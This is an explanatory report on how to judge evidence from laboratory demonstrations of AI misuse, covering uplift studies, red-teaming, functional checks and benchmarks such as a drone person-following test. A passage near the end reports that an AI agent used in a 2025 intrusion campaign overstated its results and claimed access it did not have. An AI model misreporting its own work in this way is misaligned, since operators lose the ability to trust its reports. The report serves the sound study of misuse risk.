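# Evidence standards for laboratory demonstrations of AI misuse

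## What is a misuse demonstration meant to show?

A misuse demonstration is a controlled exercise in which someone attempts a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the help of an AI system. Researchers, AI companies, government institutes and journalists run these exercises in fields like biology, cyber security and drones. The aim is to learn, before someone with bad intentions does, whether AI makes serious harm easier to cause. Demonstrations vary widely in what they can establish, and many arguments about them begin when a reader takes evidence for a modest claim as evidence for a much stronger one.

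In an invented case, a security researcher spends an afternoon asking one commercial AI model for help with a program that stands in for ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The stand-in only renames forty dummy files in a folder on the researcher's own laptop. The first two attempts fail. On the third, the researcher spots a mistake in the model's code and points it out, and the program then renames all forty files. What does this result show?

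The demonstration settles the open question of whether this model can help produce such a program. It leaves unclear how often this would work, and whether someone who could not have spotted the mistake would have succeeded. It also doesn't show whether the researcher would have finished just as quickly with a search engine, let alone whether a real criminal facing real defences would gain anything.

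### Basic terms

The researcher was testing the model's misuse capability, meaning its ability to contribute to a harmful task when someone directs it to. The person who directs the model during a demonstration is the operator. A run is one attempt at the task from start to finish under stated conditions, so there were three runs that afternoon, one of them successful. A write-up that mentioned only the last run would be misleading.

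Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that go into getting a model's best performance. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union warn that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to badly misjudge a model. The model may have abilities that don't appear under default settings, or the evaluators may have fitted their set-up too closely to the test. Demonstrations are harder still to interpret because elicitation takes skill. A model that fails after careless prompting may still be able to do the task, and an expert's success is weak evidence of what a beginner would get out of the model.

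Uplift is the gain in what a person can do with the AI over what the same kind of person can do without it. The "without" half needs its own test, the comparison condition: the same task attempted without the AI, usually with internet access. The internet belongs there because an attacker would have it anyway, and taking it away would credit the AI with whatever a search engine could have supplied. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for a third arm as well, in which the AI attempts the task alone, since otherwise one cannot tell a person who works well with a model from a person who simply passes on its output. They express uplift as a ratio:

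U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

If three people in ten manage a task unaided and six in ten manage it with the AI, U is 2. The ratio is easy to read, but it hides the size of the change. Going from one success in a hundred to five gives a U of 5 but adds only four successes per hundred people, compared with thirty in the first example. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the AI has made an incapable person capable. This seems right in principle, but a small group with no successes is weak evidence that people can't do the task unaided. If one unaided person in ten could do it, a comparison group of five would still contain no successes about 59% of the time. The invented case has a more basic problem, because nobody attempted the task without the model and so U has no denominator.

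"The same kind of person" also needs defining. A threat actor is a person or group that might cause harm, described by skill, resources and intent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes threat actors by six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. Money, for instance, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Because the attributes are separate, the taxonomy can describe mixed cases, such as a small extremist cell that has little money but is patient and knowledgeable.

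Few developers are anywhere near this specific. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve of them. The start-up Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, whereas others write only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no actor. As Zhang notes, two companies can then appear to measure the same risk while measuring changes from different baselines.

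A study can define a skill tier by setting a minimum and a maximum level of training. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) does this for a study at Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Its biological non-expert has passed at least one college-level course in a subject like microbiology but has not completed a degree in the life sciences. Its nuclear non-expert needs no background and may have taken at most two relevant courses. The training that counts as "non-expert" therefore differs even within one study. Intent is harder to recruit for, and Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a written persona with a life history and motives to act out.

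The choice of actor also determines what should count as success. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, contrast a lone, unskilled person who wants to cause a public disturbance with someone who wants to harm particular individuals. For the lone, unskilled person, it may be enough to measure whether they finish the procedure with limited supplies. Someone targeting individuals might need a certain quantity of purified toxin, so the demonstration should measure the yield of a harmless substitute.

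### Six levels of claim

The claims that people base on misuse demonstrations can be ranked from weakest to strongest. This ranking was devised for this report and has no official standing.

1. The output looks right to a reader. This needs a competent judge who has read the text, code or design.
2. The product works once. This needs a functional check, a pass-or-fail test of whether the thing does its job.
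3. It works reliably. This needs repeated runs under the same conditions, with the failures counted.
4. People of a stated skill can get it to work with the AI. This needs a number of operators of that skill, working without expert help.
5. They do better than similar people without the AI. This needs a comparison condition, preferably with chance deciding who gets the AI.
6. The gain carries over to real attackers in the field. This needs evidence from actual incidents or attempts, and some reason to think that the AI made the difference.

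The renamed files support level 2 but no higher level. They support it only for the stand-in, because a program that renames files in an open folder has not had to get past any defences.

Much of the published evidence is at a lower level than its reputation suggests. Much of it comes from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises end as soon as harmful content appears (level 1), before anyone has tried to use it. Gupta and colleagues accept that red-teaming can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but argue that it cannot show a systematic gain across a population of non-experts.

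A model that answers questions well may not enable a novice to do the work involved. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But the test measured written answers rather than laboratory work, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalled that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them.

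A control group alone does not place a study at level 5 of the six levels. The Amazon study had a proper comparison condition, but its participants wrote attack plans, which experts then graded. However well the researchers measured it, a gain in those grades means only that the plans looked better to experts, and nobody found out whether a plan would work. Romero-Severson and colleagues make the same distinction between "real uplift", a rise in practical skill in an actual laboratory, and uplift in knowledge. For this reason *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work.

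Level 6 has the least public evidence. Zimmermann (2026), in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*, reported that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic described attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons work and said that no company had yet published evidence of this kind. Such company records can show who is attempting misuse, which laboratory studies cannot, but they do not establish whether the model helped, because that requires knowing how those people would have fared without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, accordingly places the main gap in the chemical and biological evidence between demonstrated capabilities and estimates of risk.

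### Distance to harm

If a demonstration establishes its claim, the next question is how much closer AI brings anyone to causing harm. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses a metaphor of ladders and gates to answer this in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. A gate is the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the outcome is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The ladder is whatever the actor can draw on, such as expertise, money, materials, equipment and staff. Most actors already have part of the ladder. AI can add some of the missing rungs but not others. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply centrifuges.

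Musheno's ladder shows how much of the route to harm an actor has covered, whereas the six levels grade the evidence that AI supplies a given rung. The evidence can be excellent for a rung that hardly matters, because the actor still lacks everything above it, and very poor for the only rung that a well-equipped group is missing. The invented program gives a would-be extortionist one rung, but they would still need a way into a victim's computer and a way to collect the money. It adds nothing for an established criminal gang, which already has such programs.

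The picture makes every rung look equally well supported, whatever the evidence behind it. In Musheno's charts for particular fields, a rung may mark a capability shown in research, a use observed in practice, or even a safeguard. A note beneath the life sciences chart cautions that uplift in written protocols is not the same as completed biological work, but the drawing cannot show the difference.

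How much a model helps with misuse is likely to depend on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* expects lone actors to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, while still being limited by their expertise and ability to carry out the physical work. States may see less relative uplift because they are already highly capable, but even a modest improvement could matter more for them because they have specialists and advanced facilities to make use of it. A single figure for a model's "uplift" would average over these differences.

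### The dispute over "uplift"

The word "uplift" is in dispute. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary label, on the grounds that it presumes an improvement, when access to an AI may help people, hinder them or make no difference. The paper prefers "treatment effect", the ordinary term in medicine and economics for the change a treatment causes, in either direction.

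At the Los Alamos laboratory where Romero-Severson and colleagues worked, volunteers in early trials of the set-up received confident instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Later users complained that a different model's long answers slowed them down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans likewise found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models from mid-2025 often gave novices wrong advice, though models from 2026 do better.

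*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* objects that research communities use "uplift" to mean different things. RAND has used it for any increase in human performance that comes from AI access, while the UK's AI institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for weapons risks without defining a method, and OpenAI has applied it to changes between versions of a model, with no human performance involved. In machine learning, "uplift modelling" is a statistical technique for predicting which individuals will respond to a treatment.

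The word "uplift" is defensible because people who study misuse want to know whether AI makes attackers more capable, and a finding that it makes them less capable would not call for safeguards. The term is also too settled in this literature to drop. It does little damage if readers remember that measured uplift can be zero or negative, and check each time whose performance changed and compared with what.

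### Who relies on the evidence

Developers have the most direct use for misuse demonstrations. According to Zhang, their safety policies mostly promise specific safeguards if a model's tested capabilities cross a threshold, such as "material uplift" to a non-expert. These safeguards can go as far as withholding a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos over cyber security concerns. Amazon's CBRN study also informed the company's decisions about safeguards and deployment.

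A decision to release a model without a safeguard requires evidence from higher up the six levels than a decision to add one. A company inclined to add a safeguard may reasonably act on a single working demonstration, but a company that wants to release a model without one needs evidence that people do not gain from using it, which no number of isolated successes or failures will provide. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

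Governments rely on the same work. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, risk teams at government AI institutes, including the British and American ones, now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that human uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about governance and deployment. But officials often have only partial accounts, because evaluators report chemical and biological results in varying detail and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, sometimes withhold them entirely for security reasons.

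Most other people learn about this evidence from the press, where space is short and qualifications are cut first. Zimmermann's article quotes a statement from Anthropic about "potential misuse", but the headline describes AI models "misused to develop biological weapons".

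## What does a check that something works establish?

A functional check separates the lowest of the six levels of claim (the output looks right) from the next (the product works once). A pass can establish a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what was tested, what counted as passing, who judged the result and the test conditions.

### The parts of a check

In the invented ransomware case, the researcher tested a program that renames files, using an open folder on their own laptop. The pass criterion was that all forty dummy files had new names, and the researcher judged whether it was met. "It worked" would have meant something else if the program, the criterion, the judge or the conditions had been different.

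Tests rarely measure the thing people are worried about. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can find errors planted in published laboratory protocols. The result may be sound, but it isn't direct evidence that the model can help a person whose own experiment has failed. In a real failure, nobody has planted an error, and the problem may not be in the written protocol.

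Researchers should fix the pass criterion in advance and make it strict enough for a pass to be informative. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) set two criteria for each task in a laboratory trial with novices. For growing cells, success required three consecutive transfers with more than 85% of the cells alive, while the intermediate milestone required one transfer with more than 70% alive. A report that a novice "grew cells with AI help" could mean that the novice met either criterion.

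How much the judge matters depends on the criterion. Anyone can count renamed files, so it matters little that the researcher did the counting. If the criterion is that a plan seems feasible, the choice of judge may decide the result. Hong and colleagues hid from their assessors which participants had used AI, so that expectations about AI could not bias the verdicts.

Conditions include the equipment, the time, the number of attempts and any outside help. The novices in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory and could try each task as often as they liked, which is generous for people meant to represent a lone attacker. But they had no human guidance, which a real attacker might find. Conditions can therefore make a check easier than reality in one respect and harder in another, so a write-up has to state them for readers to judge whether the result overstates or understates what an attacker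 could do.

### From reading to realistic conditions

Checks also differ in how much of the product they test and how closely the conditions resemble real use. The table ranks them from weakest to strongest, beside the nearest NASA technology readiness levels.

| Strength of check | What happens | Nearest NASA levels |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by reading | An expert reads the text, code or design | 1–2 |
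| One part tested | Someone makes and tests a single component or step | 3 |
| Whole tested in the laboratory | The complete product has to work under controlled conditions | 4 |
| Whole tested in realistic conditions | The complete product has to work in conditions like those of real use | 5–7 |

NASA began developing its scale in the 1970s to judge whether a new technology was ready for a mission. At levels 1 and 2, people have observed the basic principles and worked out an application on paper. Level 3 requires proof that the critical function works, and level 4 requires the main components to work together in a laboratory, even if only roughly assembled. Levels 5 and 6 require tests in an environment that resembles the real one, such as a vacuum chamber, and level 7 requires a prototype to be tested in space. A finished system that has passed all its tests is at level 8, and one that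 has flown successfully on missions is at level 9. The scale matches the table only approximately, because NASA accepts partial assemblies at levels 4 and 5.

The table stops at level 7 because the last two levels would require a finished harmful product, and level 9 would require someone to have used it. Safety often forces researchers to stop much earlier. A security team can attack a replica of a company's network, and a drone can fly at a test range, but testing a whole biological weapon in realistic conditions would be an attack or something close to one. Biological evidence therefore tends to rank low in the table however capable the models are, and the lack of a strong check doesn't show that a biological agent or method would fail one.

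NASA's scale also leaves out how often a technology works and who can make it work. A prototype may reach level 7 on one successful flight with its designers at the controls. The table leaves out both too, and every row below the first is a variety of the second level of claim. A single pass shows only that the product worked once, however realistic the conditions.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra devised by the firm Sequitur Research. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms in simulation and design an assessment of its own first findings. A simulator can expose a missing or misplaced step that a reader might overlook, but it can produce only the kinds of failure that its makers built into it, and real laboratories have others. A pass in simulation therefore seems to be stronger evidence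 than an expert's reading but weaker than a test of one real part.

### Text that nobody tested

Much of the early alarm about chatbots and biology rested on text that people had read but not tested. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Students and instructors without scientific training, in three groups of three or four, spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested ways to obtain materials and outside help. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as anyone credibly identifies such agents.

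Nobody in the class made or tested anything. In effect, an answer passed if it resembled what an expert would have suggested. The paper's own authors, Soice and colleagues, judged this from reports that each group gave at the end of the hour. The students had no time to ask a chatbot to take them through a laboratory method. They could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear how much of what they found came from the chatbots. Soice and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness, describing the work as a qualitative classroom exercise without repeated prompts or detailed records. They also accept that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic.

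Reading the chatbots' answers did reveal one error, the omission of a requirement that makes one of the four viruses harder to produce. An expert who already knows the requirement will notice that it is missing. Reading is much less dependable for checking the small practical details that experts handle without thinking, and these can decide whether anything works in a laboratory.

The exercise is fairly direct evidence about the chatbots' safeguards in 2023, because their replies show whether they refused. They answered most questions freely, with an occasional warning. The exercise is weaker evidence about whether the advice would have worked.

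Kevin Esvelt, the MIT genetic engineer who conceived the exercise, was also among the scientists who later shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with reporters. For *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), The New York Times gave the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Another thought the logistical detail could help skilled biologists refine a plan. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the chats did not contain enough detail for someone to cause harm, and Google added that its own biologists had found that the information in its model's chats was already public.

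Asking more experts would not settle the disagreement. Even if seven experts agree that a plan looks feasible, it remains untested, and all seven may share a blind spot. A scientist who had obtained 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus told The New York Times that they were not entirely accurate but could still help someone significantly. Both claims may be right, but someone would have to follow the instructions to learn which errors mattered, and the only acceptable way to do that would be with a harmless stand-in for the virus.

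A physical object can make text seem more authoritative than it is. In 2023, Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help assemble a pathogen capable of mass death, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House. The newspaper describes the chatbot's instructions as accurate, but that must be the judgment of someone who read them, since the pieces were not assembled. The demonstration tested only one step, obtaining the pieces, and a professional genetic engineer carried it out.

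### Designs that nobody made

A computed design is more specific than a chatbot's advice because it identifies an exact molecule. The software also gives the molecule a score, but that score is still a prediction. Ekins's *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* describes the best-known case, from 2022, involving the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The company's software normally avoids molecules that it predicts to be toxic. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, its researchers had the software seek them out instead. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the chosen threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and many others were new and predicted to be more toxic than the known ones.

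According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the result made the researchers so uncomfortable that they decided not to narrow the list by computer, let alone test any of the molecules. That was surely right, but it means that 40,000 is a count of predictions. The known weapons on the list offer a partial check. Their toxicity was already established, so a scoring method that picks them out cannot be meaningless. But the team had directed the search towards that family of compounds, and the method may do much worse with unfamiliar members of the family than with familiar ones.

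Drug researchers know that predictions can differ greatly from test results. *A vending machine for drug-like molecules*, a paper on automated chemistry, cites a review of 53 projects in which researchers had screened molecules by computer. The median false-positive rate was 83%, so in a typical project about five of every six predicted hits were wrong. That rate can't be applied to the 2022 team's 40,000 molecules, because the reviewed projects modelled how a molecule fits a target's structure, whereas the team was predicting how poisonous a molecule would be to a whole animal. If it did apply, about 6,800 of the molecules would be as toxic as predicted, which would still be alarming. Nobody knows the actual false-positive rate for this list, and finding it out would mean making the molecules.

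How much this matters depends on what one thinks the study tested. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods in cancer research, treats the real finding as how little effort researchers needed to redirect a tool for designing medicines towards toxicity. No chemistry is needed to check that claim, because running the software already did so. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She argued that regulation could be premature until someone shows that the technology could readily help to develop weapons. Her objection seriously weakens the claim that AI had found 40,000 new poisons, but not the claim that the software was easy to redirect. One can accept both her objection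 and the claim about the software, and think that the ease of redirecting it already justifies some control over who can use it.

### Designs that people made and tested

When the product is safe, researchers can take the step that the drug-discovery team declined. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. The template for the designs was a small, well-studied phage that infects *E. coli* and is harmless to people.

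The success was reported worldwide, along with the number of designs that produced working viruses, which was 16. By itself, that number establishes only that models can design working viruses. The New York Times (2026) reported that the models had generated about 700,000 candidate genomes. King and colleagues selected 302 of these, managed to build 285 and tested all 285. Sixteen successes out of 285 is a rate of 5.6%, or about one working virus for every 18 genomes built.

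Dividing by 700,000 instead would give a success rate of about one in 44,000. This rate is not very informative, because generating a sequence takes almost no effort and nobody tested the rejected ones, some of which might have worked. The rate per genome built is more useful for estimating how much laboratory work a success would take, but it reflects the combined contributions of the models, the filters and the specialists who chose the candidates. The team also had to write its own gene-finding method, because none of six standard tools could find all the genes in the template.

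When the researchers sequenced the 16 working phages, nine had exactly the genome that the model had written. The other seven had picked up changes during manufacture or early growth, and some of those changes were essential to their survival. So at least nine and at most 15 of the designs would have worked as written, a rate of 3.2% to 5.3%.

The check was strong. The pass criterion was that a phage stopped *E. coli* from growing, which instruments can measure without relying on anyone's opinion. King and colleagues first confirmed that the test could give either result. As expected, the natural phage passed and a version with damage to the genes it needs to burst its host failed. They also tried all 285 genomes on another strain of *E. coli* that the designs were not meant to infect, and none stopped it from growing. If something in the procedure had been killing bacteria by accident, this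 test would probably have revealed it.

The success rate fell steeply as the designs moved away from nature. King and colleagues counted the mutations that change a protein, compared with the nearest natural genome:

| Protein-changing mutations | Genomes tested | Working phages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 25 to 50 | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| 50 to 75 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| More than 75 | 224 | 0 | 0% |

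The last row is calculated by subtraction from the 285 genomes tested. The overall rate of 5.6% is therefore an average over a few designs that often worked and many that never did. The working phages were 93.2% to 98.8% similar to their nearest natural relatives. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who was not involved, told The New York Times that they were not radically new creations.

They were not lucky copies either. Earlier research had found that about 20% of protein-changing mutations kill this phage. If each mutation acts independently, the chance that a genome survives n random ones is

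P(survival) = 0.8^n

which is about 11% for ten mutations and 0.1% for thirty. On this basis, King and colleagues expected an average survival rate of 2.3% among the designs with the fewest mutations, and practically none among the rest. The models did far better than that, so they must have learned something about which changes a phage can tolerate. Random mutation is a weak opponent, however. A harder comparison would be a set of genomes that biologists had put together from changes already seen in natural relatives.

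In the ranking above, this was a test of the whole product in the laboratory. The result does not extend to other kinds of virus. The developers had kept viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the models' training data, and the team chose its template partly because the genome is so small. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND says "we don't have a great sense" of how fast models are progressing towards harder designs (Pappas, *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*). Berke also thinks that American lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act. If so, it matters whether they can distinguish alarming text produced by a model from a laboratory test.

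### How a check can mislead

A check can have a clear criterion and careful judges and still pass people who have not done the task. This happened in one part of the trial that Hong and colleagues ran, where participants had to choose the right DNA parts from a numbered collection, decide how to join them, and then join them by hand in the laboratory. Of the 77 people with access to AI, 60 requested materials, and the original coding counted 56 of these requests as correct. Only 12 people went on to make the right product. These results made it look as though the AI had told nearly everyone what to use, and most had then failed because they lacked laboratory experience.

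Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the request lists and the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested other parts along with the correct ones. Under the original rule, someone who asked for the entire collection would apparently have passed. They instead judged each person by the parts they had tried to join in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people, including the four whom the original coding had failed, had used a wrong combination. Another four had the right parts but the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

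| Participants with AI who requested materials | Coded from requests | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parts or wrong method | 4 | 31 |
| Right choice, but no correct product | 44 | 17 |
| Correct product | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The reanalysis did not change anyone's laboratory result, and the number of people who had succeeded was still twelve. It changed the explanation for the failures, which also changed the forecast. A better chatbot may not help novices much if they fail because they lack manual skill, but the next model may remove the obstacle if they fail because the chatbot recommends the wrong parts. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that trials with newer models could find more uplift.

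The 41% figure is an upper estimate, and they present it as one. The 31 people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been the more careful participants, in which case their success rate would overstate the group's ability. Using only the last attempt is also a problem, because someone who had the right parts at first, joined them badly and then switched to the wrong parts would count as having chosen badly, even though their first failure was in the joining. The notebooks are still much better evidence than the requests, because they record what people did with the parts.

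The original coding checked a proxy for the choice of parts that was easier to observe. Demonstrations often rely on such proxies. For example, a program can run without an error message and still not do what its user wanted, and a supplier can accept an order for the wrong item. One safeguard is to ask before the test how someone could pass it while failing at the task.

### A model's own report of success

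AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, usually finish by reporting what they have done. A real intrusion campaign in 2025 shows that it is unsafe to treat this report as a check that the work succeeded. Anthropic described how a group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against roughly 30 organisations, with the AI doing most of the work. According to *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems under attack, the main limit on the campaign was that the agent regularly overstated its results. It claimed access that did not exist and presented public information as a significant discovery. The attackers had to check for themselves whether stolen credentials worked, which slowed them down.

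This can happen even if the agent is not deceptive. The same system does the work and writes the report, so a mistake in the work can carry over into the report. An agent that misreads an error message as a successful login will report that it has logged in. A functional check has to use evidence that the agent's mistake cannot affect, such as the records of the computer the agent was trying to enter.

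An agent can still run the test. If it tries a password and the target computer records a login, that record is good evidence, but the agent's summary of it is not. If the agent also wrote the test, a person needs to read the test as well as the record, because a program can print "passed" without testing anything. A success rate based only on the agent's own reports would be of unknown accuracy and, judging by the 2025 campaign, probably too high.

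The need for outside checks also affects how much a model helps an attacker. The group behind the campaign could check a password by trying it. In a laboratory, a novice who relies on a model's incorrect output that a step has succeeded may not discover the mistake for days, and may lack the skill to discover it at all.

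## How does a benchmarked measurement differ from a working demonstration?

A functional check, however strict, shows only that one product worked. It takes a benchmarked measurement to show how good a model is, whether a rival model would do better or how fast both are improving. This measurement is a score from a fixed set of tasks, with fixed scoring, repeated runs and a reference level for comparison.

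### What a benchmark adds and leaves out

Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* describes a working demonstration from 2024. Two engineers, Wenus and Robert Lukoszko, gave a drone software for finding people and flying towards them at full speed. It could recognise faces up to 10 metres away, and Wenus wrote that it "literally took just a few hours to build". The demonstration is alarming and fairly convincing, but it can't show whether a drone with newer software is better, because the two would not have faced the same test.

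NIST's *Test Methods for Evaluating Aerial Drones* (2023), from the American standards agency, allows that kind of comparison. A pilot lines the drone up with white buckets and photographs a green ring inside the bottom of each. The pilot must complete 40 alignments, with accurate landings, within a time limit, and serious faults end the trial. The photographs have no value in themselves, but every pilot faces the same 40 alignments under the same rules, so results from different years can be compared.

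A score also needs a reference level. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, AI agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human reference. Without that reference, the score would look mediocre.

To gain these advantages, researchers need tasks that they can reset easily and repeat hundreds of times, with a clear end point so that scoring is consistent. They therefore tend to work in simulation, divide a long job into parts that they score separately, and leave out the human user, whereas a real attack is not simplified in these ways. Benchmarks can include the user, though. NIST has more than fifty test methods for robots on land, in the air and in water, and uses them to measure the remote pilot's skill as well as the machine's abilities.

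### Drone-Bench

Anthropic had already run an entirely physical experiment, *Project Fetch* (2025). The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into a team with access to its model Claude and a team without. Each team had to program a robot dog to fetch beach balls. The team with Claude took about half as long, and only that team made substantial progress towards a dog that could fetch a ball by itself. The experiment had human users and a comparison condition, which most benchmarks lack. But there were only two teams, so one unusually able participant could account for much of the difference, and every repetition would have needed new people and more time with the robots.

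Project Pilot, a 2026 collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs (a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents), combined real flights with a benchmark called Drone-Bench. The task was to direct a small four-rotor drone around an office, find a particular person from a reference photograph and follow them. This ability could be useful to either a rescue team or a stalker.

The models wrote programs to steer the drone rather than steering it directly. Andon Labs explained why in *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, an online discussion of the launch. When a model issued commands one at a time, such as "go forward 3m", the drone moved too slowly to follow anyone, and the models were "really bad" at steering this way anyway.

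Andon Labs divided the mission into five subtasks:

| Subtask | What the model's program has to do |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and a flat map of obstacles |
| Localize | Work out the drone's position on the map from its camera view |
| Navigate | Plan a route between rooms and fly it, correcting for imprecise controls |
| Detect | Find the target person in the drone's video, using a photograph of their face |
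| Follow | Keep the target in view and at a steady distance as they move |

The company then built a simulated version of each subtask, so that models could attempt it many times without anyone setting up a drone. To set the reference level, its staff worked with AI coding agents to write a program for each subtask. These programs, joined together, completed the whole mission on the real drone. A model passed a subtask if it did at least as well as the reference program.

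Anthropic describes the reference as what AI experts who are not full-time roboticists can achieve with modern tools. That is a sensible target for testing whether models can replace such a team. But nobody attempted the mission without AI for comparison, so even a high score does not measure uplift.

Andon Labs consulted Anthropic on the design but ran the tests itself and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark. Withholding access is a safeguard because a developer that can see the tasks may train its models on them, even by accident. This matters especially here because an Anthropic model ranked first.

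Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4o and ending with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models got further on every subtask. By mid-2026, the best had matched the reference on everything except Reconstruct, where they reached about 47% of it. Separate drone demonstrations could not have shown this trend, because each would have used a different drone, room and definition of success.

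### The best run and the average run

Over ten simulations, models reached the reference at least once on four of the five subtasks. The average performance of Fable 5, the best model, reached it on only three. According to Anthropic and Andon Labs, average performance trailed best performance by about six months, and Fable 5's average in mid-2026 roughly matched the best single runs from the start of the year.

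The best of ten runs overstates how well a model usually performs. A model that reaches the reference one time in five has about an 89% chance of reaching it at least once in ten attempts. People who film a demonstration usually show the attempt that worked, so a video of a successful flight is closer to a best run than to an average one, and viewers rarely learn how many attempts came before it.

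An average can also mislead, because runs far above the reference can raise a model's average to the reference even when many other runs fall short. Someone who wants to know how often the drone would lose its target needs the share of runs that passed.

Whether a model's success rate on the first attempt or over several attempts matters more for misuse depends on the consequences of a failure. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a technology company's summary of OpenAI's results, gives both figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. With three more attempts, Astra solved nearly all of the tasks it had failed at first, but Sol solved fewer than a third of those it had failed. Most of Astra's failures were slips, while Sol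 seems to have been unable to do most of the tasks it failed. An attacker studying a program on their own computer can try again, so the four-attempt figure is the relevant one. A drone that hits a wall in front of its target may not get another attempt, so the first-attempt figure matters more in that case.

The six-month gap may be the most useful number from Drone-Bench. If it held elsewhere, a first success would give governments and companies about half a year's notice before success became routine. But it comes from one benchmark over about two years. It also describes progress from one model to the next, so an attacker whose model succeeds once in ten runs today would need its successor to get dependable results.

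### The real flight

Andon Labs also had Fable 5 attempt the whole mission on the real drone. Its program detected and followed a person noticeably better than the reference program did, but it couldn't get the drone from one room to another. Mistakes in its map of the office caused errors in its estimate of the drone's position and then in its route. At one point it flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

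In simulation, Fable 5 had reached the reference on both Localize and Navigate. The two results are compatible because Andon Labs scored the subtasks separately, so a bad map would not necessarily have lowered the later scores. In the air, the program had to use its own map. A program that performed each of the five steps correctly 90% of the time, given good input from the previous step, would complete the mission only about 59% of the time.

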